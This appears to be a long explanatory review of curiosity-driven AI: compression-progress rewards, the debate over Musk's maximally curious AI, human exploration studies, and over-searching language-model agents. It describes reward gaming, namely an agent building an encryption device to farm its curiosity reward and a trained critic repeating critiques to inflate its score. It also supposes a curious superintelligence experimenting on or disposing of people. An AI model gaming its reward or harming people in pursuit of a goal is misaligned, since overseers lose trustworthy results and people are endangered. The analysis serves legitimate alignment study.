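Suppose the device draws a random 128-bit key and uses it to encrypt a string of a million ones. The output looks random, so the agent's compressor must store all million bits. The device then reveals the key. The agent can now replace the stored output with an instruction, perhaps 100 bits long, to encrypt a million ones with that key. This saves about 999,900 bits, and the agent can start another round with a new key. In the first round it must also store a description of the cipher, which might take a few thousand bits, but it can reuse this in every later round.

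The agent built the device, so it knows that the output is a million encrypted ones. This knowledge doesn't reduce the reward, because the compressor has to reproduce the exact output, and it can't do that without the key. Trying all $2^{128}$ keys at a trillion per second would take about $10^{19}$ years.

Adding up the rewards over the agent's life shows how good the device is by the agent's own standard:

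$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_{t+1} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[C(p_t,h_{t+1}) - C(p_t,h_t)\big] + C(p_0,h_0) - C(p_T,h_T)$$

The term in square brackets is the number of bits needed to store new data when they arrive, $C(p_0,h_0)$ is a fixed starting value, and the last term is the length of the final description. The ideal data therefore take many bits to store on arrival but have a short final description. A compressor that can always store data unchanged never needs much more than one bit for each bit it observes, so it can save at most about one bit per bit observed. The device achieves more than 99.9% of this maximum, so no scientific discovery could do noticeably better per bit observed.

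An obvious fix is to penalize the agent for new data when they arrive. The bracketed terms then drop out, and the total reward is the starting length minus the final length. An agent with that goal does best in the dark room, where its history stays short.

Schmidhuber also suggests a measure that adds the logarithm of the compressor's running time to its length, so that halving the time reduces the measure by one bit. This barely affects the device, because even if decrypting the stream takes a hundred times as long as copying it, the extra time adds less than 7 bits.

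### Which agents the device would attract

The device works on a compressor that can run the cipher but cannot search for the key. A small neural network might be unable to use the key even after seeing it, and would then treat the whole round as noise. A simpler device would work better on this network, such as a screen that shows one random picture until the network has memorised it, then shows another. If each picture has 200 black or white pixels and the network needs ten showings to memorise it, the network can save up to 1,800 of the 2,000 bits per picture.

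By contrast, an ideal compressor would always have the shortest possible description. It would describe the encrypted stream as a million ones encrypted with a particular key as soon as the stream arrived, so receiving the key later would not shorten the description. But an agent with this compressor could never earn a reward for compression progress, even for discovering the law of gravity, because its compressor cannot improve. Schmidhuber says explicitly that his theory is about observers with limited computing power, and the device exploits those observers.

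The relevant limit is on the agent's search for programs that print the data. Herrmann and Schmidhuber analyse a version of complexity that limits only how long a program may run. It is the length of the shortest program that prints the data within $r$ steps. For the encrypted stream, a program that contains the key is short and fast, so this measure is about 228 bits both before and after the key appears, even though the agent has difficulty finding that program.

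An ideal Bayesian agent that seeks information gain and knows how the device works can learn at most 128 bits per round, as with the seed of a pseudorandom generator. If it models the keys as random draws, each key is noise and the agent gains nothing. The table compares the device with a machine that tosses a coin a million times.

| Agent | Reward per round from the encryption device | Reward from a million coin flips |
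|---|---|---|
| Compressor that can run the cipher but not search for the key | about 999,900 bits saved | 0 |
| Compressor that always has the shortest description | 0 | 0 |
| Ideal Bayesian that counts each key or flip as a fact | 128 bits gained | 1,000,000 bits gained |
| Ideal Bayesian that counts them as noise | 0 | 0 |

The Bayesian that counts facts would rather toss coins than use Yudkowsky's device, because tossing coins is almost 8,000 times more rewarding, so it will still manufacture its own data. The Bayesian that counts keys and flips as noise isn't drawn to either, and if its prior has finite entropy, no machine it builds can give it unlimited information. This protection requires exact beliefs about a source the agent already understands, and no practical agent has such beliefs about everything it might build.

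### What the example refutes

Schmidhuber anticipates part of the objection by presenting curiosity mainly as a means. The real goal of many systems, he writes, is to solve externally posed problems. He argues that a sufficiently powerful learner would discover for itself when exploring helps, but that this is impractical for a learner with limited computing power and rare rewards, so designers should build curiosity in. He assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, and sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

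It is unclear how much more he claimed in his talk. Yudkowsky remembers him offering compression progress as the only goal an advanced AI would need. The New Atlantis describes him explaining curiosity, art and humour but doesn't mention that claim.

Even when curiosity is only a means, the problem remains if the agent adds its curiosity reward to the outside reward, as the million-pixel screen showed. If each saved bit is worth only a millionth of a point of outside reward, every round of the device is still worth about one point.

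The device looks no less attractive in light of Herrmann and Schmidhuber's recent work. They define an object's interestingness as the future compression progress the agent can expect from it, and they call an object most interesting when it allows a shorter description of what the agent has already stored, as a revealed key does. They also proved that the chance of further progress falls exponentially with the computing effort since the last breakthrough. An agent relying on this result would soon give up on an encrypted stream with no key, but the device provides a breakthrough in every round.

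Readers of Yudkowsky's account disagree about what the example establishes. On one reading it refutes the idea that understanding the world is valuable in itself. On another, which is closer to how Yudkowsky uses it, it shows how hard it is to foresee what would maximise a goal. Schmidhuber thought of science and art because those are the ways people make compression progress, while a more capable agent would search through options that people never consider. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, drew the wider conclusion that no simple design will make an advanced AI safe, and that designers should have it learn human values in detail. (Schmidhuber co-edited the volume in which that paper appeared.)

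The second reading is more convincing. Someone can value understanding as one good among many without wanting to spend a lifetime on puzzles with no other purpose. The device does refute the claim that the number of bits saved measures the understanding people value.

The agent's ability to tamper with its own inputs, which some readers blame, is only part of the problem. The agent doesn't falsify its reward, since its description of its history really does get shorter. Even an agent that couldn't build anything would prefer an encryption device that someone else built to a laboratory.

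### The proposal for a maximally curious AI

Elon Musk proposed curiosity as a safety measure when he launched his AI company, xAI, in 2023. Shin (2023) reports in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I* that Musk thought the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity more interesting than its absence, and more interesting than all the other planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system combined. He preferred curiosity to programming morality into an AI, which would require someone to decide whose morality to use.

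He made a stronger case in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that eliminating humanity would free enough material for only a tiny increase in the number of robots, and would destroy the information humanity contains and any chance of seeing how it develops. Earth intercepts about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, which supports the first point, since machines spread across the solar system would give up very little by leaving Earth alone. The loss would also be permanent, whereas the AI could use Earth's material later. And because people keep changing, there would always be something new to learn from them.

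The argument depends on extra machines being worth little to the AI. Musk says that more copies of the same robot add almost nothing of interest. This is false for an agent that maximises compression progress, because it earns as much reward from another encryption device with fresh keys as from the first. Schmidhuber estimates that a brain could store about $10^5$ bits a second over a life of $3 \times 10^9$ seconds, or $3 \times 10^{14}$ bits in total. Even if an agent compressed that record to nothing, it would save no more bits than it would gain in three and a half days from a device running a thousand rounds a second.

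In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), the blogger Scott Alexander predicted that most formal definitions of curiosity would have a "superstimulus" that people find very boring. His example was random noise, which might count as more complex than human beings. The encryption device is a better example because it is a superstimulus even under a measure that gives noise no value.

Musk may have in mind something closer to human curiosity than to any formula. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* argues that this makes the goal no easier to specify. People care more about gossip than about how many valence electrons carbon has, though the latter is far more fundamental. Their curiosity depends on their other values, so a designer who wanted to reproduce it would have to decide whose preferences to use and how to make an AI share them, which are the problems Musk hoped to avoid.

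An AI that had the right kind of curiosity and found people interesting might still treat them badly. Alexander points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and that the flies usually fare badly as a result. The AI could make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half. It could also scan everyone, dispose of the originals and learn the rest from simulations, or lose interest once it had learned the general principles.

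Patel objected that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could make from the same atoms. Musk replied that understanding the universe requires different types of intelligence as well as a large amount of it. This is a reason to keep some people, but it doesn't settle how many or in what conditions. Patel also noted that an AI could create a million varieties of robot. Musk said he hoped Grok, xAI's chatbot, would want human civilisation to expand. He did not expect humans to control something vastly more intelligent than themselves, and he said his plan would improve the odds but not guarantee success.

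Developers may also be unable to give an AI this goal at all. In *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to their book on AI risk, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. They cite Grok as evidence, which called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after xAI instructed it not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. They add that an AI that did put truth above everything else would be lethal, because happy, free people are not an efficient means of producing truths.

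The Grok incident is good evidence that instructions can misfire, but that is a problem for every proposed goal, including obedience. Alexander concedes that xAI's difficulty here is mostly one that all developers share. He favors obedience because it is easier to reverse. An owner can tell an obedient AI to be curious, and tell it to stop if it starts to dissect people, but an AI whose final goal is curiosity has no reason to obey.

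Musk's companies have kept the idea. SpaceX acquired xAI in early 2026. Its IPO filing, as published by ChainCatcher, describes Grok as designed to seek truth and ties it to Musk's mission of helping humanity understand the universe. According to Huxiu's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk told the biographer Walter Isaacson in October that pursuing truth and deep curiosity about everything were still the most important principles for making AI safe. He expected a superintelligence to treat people much the way people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, observing them from a distance. He also warned that training a model to accept contradictory claims could drive it insane, as happens to the computer HAL in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

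That warning concerns honesty, not curiosity. A rule against asserting falsehoods gives an AI no reason to build an encryption device, because it doesn't require the AI to gather as many truths as possible. But it also gives the AI no reason to protect anyone. Patel observed that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union sought the truth about physics while serving those governments. Musk answered that people trapped in such a system don't necessarily believe in it. That explains the physicists' conduct, but it doesn't show that seeking truth would make an AI care about people.

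### Curiosity as a means

Soares argues in *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* that an AI can gather all the information it needs without valuing information for itself. A capable AI will have to notice what surprises it and investigate until it understands, as curiosity leads people to do. But it could do this because it has worked out that understanding will help it reach some other goal. He compares this to a robot that wants to fetch coffee, which will avoid being hit by a truck even if it doesn't fear death, because it couldn't fetch the coffee afterwards. An AI's investigating things is therefore no evidence that it values knowledge for its own sake, or that it would keep people around to learn about them. Soares also thinks that keeping people around would be an inefficient way to satisfy curiosity even for an AI that had it.

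An agent that values information by how much it would improve its decisions would place no value on a revealed key unless some useful action depended on it. It would build the encryption device only if it had a practical use for encrypted ones.

The essayist Gwern, commenting on Soares's argument, adds that curiosity develops only where it is useful, as it is for an animal that has to learn within one lifetime and cannot copy what others know. A fleet of robots that pool their experience could explore without any curious members. Each robot would act on one hypothesis until it succeeded or was destroyed, and the fleet would learn from the result, which is Thompson sampling spread over a population.

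Another commenter expects powerful AI systems to have curiosity drives anyway. A superintelligent planner could work out when to investigate, but developers first have to train something that capable, and a curiosity reward is an effective way to improve an agent on the way there. The results in *Montezuma's Revenge* offer limited support for this. A designer might be able to remove the drive once the agent plans well enough to do without it. The designer would need a way to tell when the agent had reached that point, and to check that training had not already made curiosity one of its goals.

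## People searching an environment with a random region

Researchers have long believed that people, unlike curious machines, are not prone to the noisy-television problem. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, using a search task in which most of the environment was random.

### The task

Participants saw a picture on a screen with three grey disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. They had to find one of three pictures of banknotes, which paid 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. Finding any of them ended the round, and each participant played five rounds. The researchers gave them no map and did not tell them whether the same click would always have the same result.

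The environment had 61 states, each with its own picture. Six of them formed a path to a reward. At each of these six, one disk led a step forward and another led to one of two traps. The only way out of a trap led back to the start of the path. At the fourth picture on the path, the remaining disk led into a region of 50 pictures with no rewards. There, one disk always led back to the path, and the other two led to another of the 50 pictures at random.

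The path always led to the same reward. The other two rewards existed, but a participant at the end of the path had only about one chance in 100 million of reaching either. The analysis covers 57 of the 63 people who took part. The reward on the path was 2 francs for 21 of them, 3 francs for 19 and 4 francs for 17. They all knew the three amounts, so those who found 2 francs could hope to double their money, while those who found 4 knew there was nothing better. Searching longer took more time but cost them no money.

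### Novelty, surprise and information gain

The researchers compared three drives that might lead someone back to the random region. One is novelty, a preference for rarely visited states. If a state $s$ makes up a share $p(s)$ of everything the agent has seen so far, its novelty is $-\log p(s)$. Another is surprise, which depends on what the agent expected after its last action. *Novelty is not surprise* (Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a kitchen whose fridge is away for repair. If you knew that someone would collect the fridge, the empty space is novel but not surprising. Conversely, if a fair coin flip decides which of two familiar pictures appears, each picture is surprising but hardly novel.

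The random region contains 50 of the 58 pictures without a reward, so the agent sees each of them less often, on average, than each of the other eight until it spends 50/58 (86%) of its time there. A novelty-seeker would be just as attracted to 50 pictures that appeared in a fixed order. A surprise-seeker responds to the randomness itself, because each random jump has an entropy of $\log_2 50$, or about 5.6 bits, however well the agent knows the region.

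The third drive, information gain, measures how much the agent's forecast for an action changes when it sees the result. Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated 500 agents with each drive, with perfect memory and no interest in money:

| Drive | Median clicks to find the reward the first time | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 57 | Shorter searches, less time in the random region |
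| Novelty | 68 | Longer searches, more time in the random region |
| Surprise | 74 | Over half were stuck in the region by round five |
| None (random clicks) | 236 | No change |

The information-gain agents lost interest partly because their prior strongly favoured predictable actions. Under that prior, the expected gain is about 7 bits for an untried click and about 0.007 bits for a click tried once. The expected gain rises again if a second try brings up a different picture, then shrinks with further tries.

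### What the participants did

People did not search at random. Between the first and second halves of their first search, the share of time they spent in the traps fell by about 14 percentage points, and the share they spent in the random region rose by about the same amount.

After the first round, participants could have gone straight back to the reward, six clicks from the start of the path. The group with 2 francs kept exploring the random region, and their searches were no shorter in round five than in round two. The correlation between round and search length was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.37. The data favour no trend over some trend by a factor of 3.7, which is modest evidence from 21 people.

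Participants who had already found a larger reward had less to gain from searching further, so they explored less. The value of that reward had a correlation of about −0.5 with both search length and the share of time spent in the random region. But some participants who had found 4 francs still spent time in that region.

This last result is the best evidence that the region attracts people for reasons unrelated to money, but it is also the least secure. A careless click at the fourth picture also leads into the region, so some of these visits may have been mistakes. But the researchers also excluded three people from this group for inattention because they took more than three times the group's average number of clicks, and these people may have been the keenest explorers.

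Afterwards, the researchers gave participants nine of the pictures without rewards, including one from the random region, mixed with a new picture that was not part of the environment, and asked them to draw the connections. Thirty of the 57 drew the whole path correctly, so most weren't simply lost. Nobody connected the new picture to the fourth picture on the path, but 28% of participants connected the one from the random region to it. Half of them had never made that particular jump, so they had apparently understood that the disk could lead to any picture in the region.

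To find out which drive best explained people's choices, the researchers fitted a model of each drive to two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. A fourth model had no intrinsic reward and explored only because it started with optimistic estimates of what each click would earn. The novelty model was the best for most people, with information gain second, and it came first in all three reward groups. *Novelty drives human exploration even when it is suboptimal* (Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison of the three drives, reported a 99% probability that novelty was the most common drive. The novelty model predicted over 40% of clicks in round one and over 60% in round five, compared with 33% for guessing.

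The best-fitting model is much more complicated than the simulated novelty-seekers, whose searches grew longer from round to round while people's stayed about the same length. To reproduce people's steady search length, it combines novelty-seeking with habits, forgetting and a desire for money, using 27 adjustable parameters. Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of the data and don't claim that it is how people think. The comparison between drives is still informative, because the information-gain and surprise models had the same 27 parameters and fitted less well.

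### When people can measure their progress

Two other experiments gave people a few activities to choose from and told them after every guess whether they were right. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021), 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked. In three of the four monster families, a rule linked a monster's appearance to its taste in food, while in the fourth the answer was random every time. After 15 practice guesses with each family, participants made 250 more with whichever families they chose. The researchers asked about half of them to learn as much as possible about all four families and told them to expect a test. The others could do as they pleased.

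| Family | Share of guesses, told to learn | Share of guesses, left free |
|---|---|---|
| One feature varies and decides | 20.6% | 33.0% |
| Two features vary, one decides | 19.3% | 21.4% |
| Two features decide together | 23.2% | 22.2% |
| Random | 36.9% | 23.4% |

An even split would give each family 25% of the choices, so the people without a learning goal neither sought out the random family nor clearly avoided it. Those with a learning goal chose it more often than any other family.

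Ten and colleagues then modelled each person's choices using the success rate over the last 15 guesses with a family and learning progress, which was the change in success rate within those 15 guesses. A model with both fitted better than a model with either alone for over 70% of people in each group. The instruction to learn made people favour families with low success rates but didn't change how much weight they gave to progress. People who mainly followed progress chose the random family less often than people who mainly sought low success rates. They were also more likely to master all three learnable families (64% compared with 35%). The researchers sorted people by their choices, so this doesn't prove that following progress caused the better results.

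Chance can also easily inflate the study's measure of progress. The measure counts falls in success rate as well as rises, so that a learner would return to something they had begun to forget. In the random family, where half of all guesses are right, chance alone produces an average "progress" of about 14 percentage points, compared with none in a family that someone has completely mastered. Replacing negative values with zero in a progress reward causes the same bias. Even so, the study is part of the evidence behind the progress reward in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*.

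In the second experiment of *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration* (Poli, Meyer and colleagues, 2022), 55 students guessed where three characters would reappear from behind a hedge. One character's position varied widely around a centre that rarely moved, another stayed close to a centre that often moved, and the third was in between. Students could switch characters at any time and earned nothing for good guesses.

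An increase of one standard deviation in recent progress reduced the odds that students would leave a character by about 12%, while novelty had no clear effect. When they did switch, an advantage of one standard deviation in novelty multiplied the odds of choosing a character by 2.4, compared with 1.3 for expected progress, although the effect of novelty faded over time. The students' guesses did not improve with the noisiest character, which was also the one they liked least. In *Exploration in 4‐year‐old children is guided by learning progress and novelty*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2024) found that 102 young children playing a similar game also preferred characters that were newer and offered more progress.

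### Why the results differ

The experiments conflict less than they seem to, because they used different kinds of noise. In the random region, almost every click brings up a picture the participant has rarely seen. The random family of monsters keeps showing the same few monsters, and only the answers change. Someone who seeks novelty therefore has a reason to return to the random region but not to the random family. An experiment could test this by comparing a region that jumps at random among three pictures with one that shows 50 pictures in a fixed order. If people are seeking novelty, they should prefer the region with 50 pictures.

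Progress is also much harder to track in the picture task. The region has 100 disks with random results, so trying each one 15 times, as the monster study's measure requires, would take 1,500 clicks, and the median search took fewer than 100. Participants could treat the whole region as a single activity, but they weren't asked for predictions, so they had no success rate to track.

Instructions seem to matter as well. The people who spent the most time on the random family had been told they would be tested on all four families, which implies that all four could be learned. The people who spent the most time in the random region knew that better rewards existed somewhere. In both cases the researchers had given them a reason to think that the noise might contain something useful. Modirshanechi and colleagues accept that it was rational for the group with 2 francs to keep searching, and object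 only to how much of the search went into the random region.

Task length explains less of this persistence. Participants in the monster study had to make 250 guesses whatever they chose, so leaving the random family saved them no time. In the picture task, people kept going back to the random region even though leaving it would have ended the experiment sooner.

Neither of the two larger experiments compared novelty directly with learning progress. Modirshanechi and colleagues did not fit a separate learning-progress model because they expected it to behave like information gain. Ten and colleagues left novelty out of their main model because in their task it depended only on a person's own earlier choices. The hedge experiment compared the two and found that people used both.

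### A shortcut for limited memory

Seeking novelty may be a sensible shortcut for someone who can't remember everything, because it requires only one count per picture, or 58 for the pictures without rewards. Computing information gain requires a count for each possible result of each click, which comes to 10,614 counts with 174 disks and 61 pictures. Simulated novelty-seekers were only a little slower to find the reward at first, taking 68 clicks compared with 57 for information-gain seekers, but they later wasted clicks by returning repeatedly to a region where they had nothing more to gain.

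Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) therefore call people's strategies "suboptimal but computationally cheap" in *Even if suboptimal, novelty drives human exploration*, an earlier version of the paper. But their fitted model doesn't rely on simple counts alone. It also learns where each click leads and uses this to plan routes to novel pictures, which takes much of the memory that the shortcut was supposed to save. People may do little of this planning, though. Xu and colleagues had 12 people search a smaller environment with no randomness. They found that novelty again explained exploration best, and that people rarely used what they knew of the layout to plan ahead.

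These experiments don't give designers of curious machines a clear fix to copy. Some people were guided by their own progress and mostly avoided the random monsters, while others took a low success rate as a reason to keep trying. An agent built to imitate the people in the picture task would keep returning to the random region.

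## Language-model agents that choose what to investigate

A language-model search agent writes a query, reads the results, and repeats this until it answers. It usually has no intrinsic reward. Developers often train it by rewarding only a correct final answer, so it earns nothing by reading noise. But this reward doesn't distinguish the searches that helped from those that didn't, so some developers have added a reward for gaining information.

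### Rewarding a search for what it reveals about one answer

In *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called InfoReasoner in this way. To estimate the model's beliefs, they sampled 12 answers without the retrieved document and 12 with it. A second model grouped answers that imply each other, such as "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein". The belief in a group is the total probability the model gives to the sampled answers in it.

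The obvious reward is the fall in the entropy of these beliefs. Suppose the question is where the band Buzzcocks formed, and the model divides its belief equally between Bolton, which is correct, and Manchester. A misleading page then raises Manchester to 90%. The entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.469, so the agent earns 0.531 bits for becoming confidently wrong. Hu and colleagues therefore rewarded something else:

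$$r = \log p(c^* \mid C) - \log p(c^* \mid B)$$

Here $c^*$ is the group containing the correct answer, $C$ is the question with the document, and $B$ is the question without it. The misleading page now scores $\log_2(0.1/0.5)$, or −2.32 bits.

The entropy measure can also be negative, when a document leaves the model less certain. Hu and colleagues attribute this to language models being imperfect Bayesians, and regard the negative values as a useful penalty for confusing documents. But a perfect Bayesian can also become less certain after one observation, as in the suspect coin example. If the model starts out 90% sure of Manchester and an accurate page brings it back to an even split, the entropy measure penalises the page by 0.531 bits, while the reward they used gives it 2.32 bits.

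The agent's total reward is 1 for a correct final answer, plus $\lambda$ times the average gain per search. Irrelevant facts can't increase this reward. A page of random digits is new to the model but doesn't change the probability of Bolton, so its gain is zero, and it lowers the average if the other searches helped. If the model starts with 10% on the correct answer, the gain from a document can't exceed 3.32 bits, which is the amount the agent reading the printed list got from a single random digit. The drawback is that someone has to know the answer already, which is easy for a training set of quiz questions but impossible for an open research question.

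On seven question-answering benchmarks, the version with 3 billion parameters averaged 34.6%, compared with 29.9% when $\lambda = 0$, which leaves only the reward for correct answers. The version with 7 billion parameters averaged 39.1%, against 36.9% for the best competitor. Hu and colleagues conclude that $\lambda = 0.6$ is best and that putting more weight on information does harm. The evidence is weak, because the scores go up and down as $\lambda$ rises (32.7% at 0.2, 31.5% at 0.4, 34.6% at 0.6, 30.4% at 0.8 and 32.0% at 1), which looks partly like chance. The agent's resistance to novel but irrelevant text follows from the formula, but they didn't test it with a source of such text.

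*OpenReward* (2025) trained a model to judge long pieces of work with the help of tools, and rewarded it for using them only if its final judgement was right. The model searched too much when it was rewarded for using tools even if its judgement was wrong, and too little when it was rewarded only for the final judgement.

### Searching when there is nothing to find

Over-searching also occurs in agents that nobody rewarded for gathering information. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues measured it in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) with 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable questions were about the future, rested on a false premise (such as how many eggs tigers lay), or left out a necessary detail, so the right response was to decline to answer.

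Access to a search tool raised the average accuracy of nine models on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But the share of unanswerable questions that they declined to answer fell from 54.7% to 47.7%, and the cost per correct response doubled. When the researchers let OpenAI's o4-mini search more, its accuracy levelled off after about seven searches, while the cost kept rising and the model declined unanswerable questions less and less often.

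One reason is that documents mostly record what people know. For the unanswerable questions, only 13–22% of the retrieved documents indicated that there was no answer. When all the retrieved documents did, the models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more. Xie and colleagues suggest that a model otherwise treats the lack of an answer as a sign that it hasn't searched enough. Some of the people guessing about the random monsters seem to have reasoned the same way.

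Agents also keep searching when they could already answer. Search-R1 is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to search before answering. *When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (2026) interrupted it before each search on 200 questions and tested whether the evidence so far was enough for a correct answer. The evidence was enough before 143 of the 523 searches (27.3%). On 60 questions the unnecessary searches only added extra work, but on 10 the agent replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Stopping as soon as the evidence was enough would have raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 51.5%.

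In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) built a broken search tool, the closest thing to a noisy television in this research. Whatever the agent searched for, the tool returned a paragraph that belonged to a different question. The agent had eight actions. After each search, the researchers asked the model whether the result was useful. They asked in a copy of the conversation so that the question could not affect what the agent did next.

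The models called 97–100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they searched until they ran out of actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 got five useless results in a row on 284 questions and answered only one of them. When the researchers forced it to answer all 284 at that point, it got 114 right. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters succeeded 15–17% of the time when they answered at that point and at most 7% of the time when they continued.

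These agents had already recognised the results as worthless, but this hardly changed what they did. They differ in this from an entropy-seeking agent, which values static. A better model of the noise would therefore not have helped them.

### Search costs and stopping rules

Zhang, Wan and colleagues tried several ways of getting the agents to act on their own judgements. When the prompt stated the number of actions and warned that an unanswered question counted as wrong, the smaller models answered only on their last action. Doubling the limit to 16 roughly doubled their searches with the broken tool but produced no more correct answers. Deducting 0.05 points per search, with a correct answer worth 1 point, didn't change this. The deduction only partly changed the behavior of the larger Qwen3-32B.

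A rule outside the model worked better. After the model had called five results in a row useless, the software removed every option except answering. This raised every model's success rate with the broken tool. Averaged over six conditions, including one in which the tool worked normally, Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 50.1% to 59.8%. Only Claude Sonnet 5 based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without being prompted to, so newer models may need the rule less.

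Instructions did more for the unanswerable questions. Xie and colleagues compared four remedies, with these averages over six models:

| Remedy | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions declined | Cost per correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Tell the model it may decline | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Show it examples of declining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
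| Have it first assess whether an answer exists | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Add documents saying there is no answer | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Resource use is measured as one unit for each token generated, a quarter of a unit for each token read, and 500 units for each search. Even with the best remedy, the models tried to answer more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

Other stopping rules differ mainly in what they monitor. The rule in *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) ends the search after several consecutive results of little use, and can also make an agent continue if it tries to stop too early. *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) lists the claims that an answer requires and stops once the evidence supports each of them. This cut redundant searches and largely preserved accuracy, but it depends on having the right list. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping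 Rules for Document Screening* (Fletcher and Stevenson, 2026) uses the value of information to decide when a patent examiner or medical reviewer should stop reading, which requires assigning values to the effort of reading and the harm of missing something.

The controller in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) relies mainly on novelty. It lets the agent continue as long as its searches find new documents, even if parts of the question haven't been covered, and intervenes or stops when they no longer do. This suits an agent that keeps finding the same pages. It would probably fail with the broken search tool, because the unrelated paragraphs that tool returns are always new. A safeguard checks that the agent's queries haven't drifted from the original question, but the broken tool can return unrelated results even when the queries are relevant.

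Some agents have the opposite problem and ignore valuable information. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, placed complete solutions in the environments where agents were working. In 97.5% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday tasks in simulated apps, the model gpt-oss-120b saw documentation for a command that would display the solution. It used the command in 0.5% of attempts. Some models may have regarded using the solution as cheating. But instructions to explore first also improved performance on the original tasks, which had no planted solutions, so the agents do seem to have been missing useful information.

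### Endless variants of a task

An agent that chooses its own tasks faces the second failure more directly. Many of the tasks it can make learning progress on aren't worth learning. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an agent that keeps learning to arrange silverware in slightly different ways. If each arrangement counts as a separate task, its success rate rises separately with practice. The agent can therefore make progress forever, as it could with a screen of pixels that each had a separate bias.

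One remedy is to ask a language model which tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do. A test in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of *Minecraft*, included 15 worthwhile tasks, 90 trivial variants (such as collecting two, three or four pieces of wood) and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always failed. The program weighted each task by the agent's learning progress on it, then multiplied the weight by 0.001 if GPT-3 labelled the task boring. If all 105 learnable tasks offered equal progress and GPT-3 labelled only the variants boring, the variants would take up 86% of the agent's practice without this filter and 0.6% with it.

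An agent that chose tasks at random learned 3 of the 15 worthwhile tasks, one guided by learning progress learned 9, and one that also had the filter learned 14. The filtered agent also learned more tasks in total (82, compared with 55 without the filter), presumably because many variants become easy once the agent has the basic skill. The experiment shows that trivial variants can distract an agent guided by learning progress, although the researchers supplied those variants and made them easy to recognise. GPT-3's filter did about as well as one that used the researchers' own list, but telling an important research question from an unimportant one is much harder.

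*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) removed the fixed list of tasks. A language model generates a task and writes the code for the simulated world and the reward. Another check then compares the task with the most similar ones in an archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. In principle, the system could write the code for Yudkowsky's encryption device, but a language model would probably reject the second encrypted message as a repeat of the first.

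*Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) searches for the measure of interest itself, a program that scores new mathematical concepts. It selects the program that leads to the most external reward in the long run, so a person still has to specify that reward.

### Pleasing the judge

A system that relies on a model to judge what is interesting may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues warn that if developers trained a task generator to produce whatever the model rated as interesting, the ratings might stop being a good indicator of interest. They propose regularly updating the model with human feedback.

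In their own experiments, the generator was under little pressure to satisfy the judge, because the judge only filtered tasks and nobody trained the generator to satisfy it. Training did apply that pressure in a related setting, described in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), where a model earned reward when its critiques of other texts resembled critiques written by people. When the score measured how many of the human points the model had covered, it produced too many critiques. Under a better scoring method, it later began repeating identical critiques, and its reward for similarity rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then told the judge to check for repetition.

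This is good evidence that agents would game a judge of how interesting tasks are, though the experiment didn't include one. The agents would probably produce a stream of tasks that sound new but teach little, which the judge was supposed to prevent.

### Rewarding a change of belief

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis, writes and runs code to test it, and earns a reward if the result changes the language model's belief about the hypothesis. The researchers call this change "Bayesian surprise", following Itti and Baldi. They use it instead of asking a model what is interesting, arguing that even scientists disagree about that.

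The system asks the model several times whether the hypothesis is true, both before and after showing it the result. Suppose 8 of 10 answers are "true" beforehand. The method adds one imaginary "true" answer and one imaginary "false" answer, which gives an estimate of 9/12, or 75%. If only 1 of 10 answers is "true" afterwards, combining both rounds with the imaginary answers gives 10/22, or 45%. The system gives the hypothesis a point because the estimate crossed 50%. A hypothesis that went from 6 "true" answers to 10 would get no point, because its estimate started above 50% and only rose. A tree search then tries more hypotheses related to those that got points.

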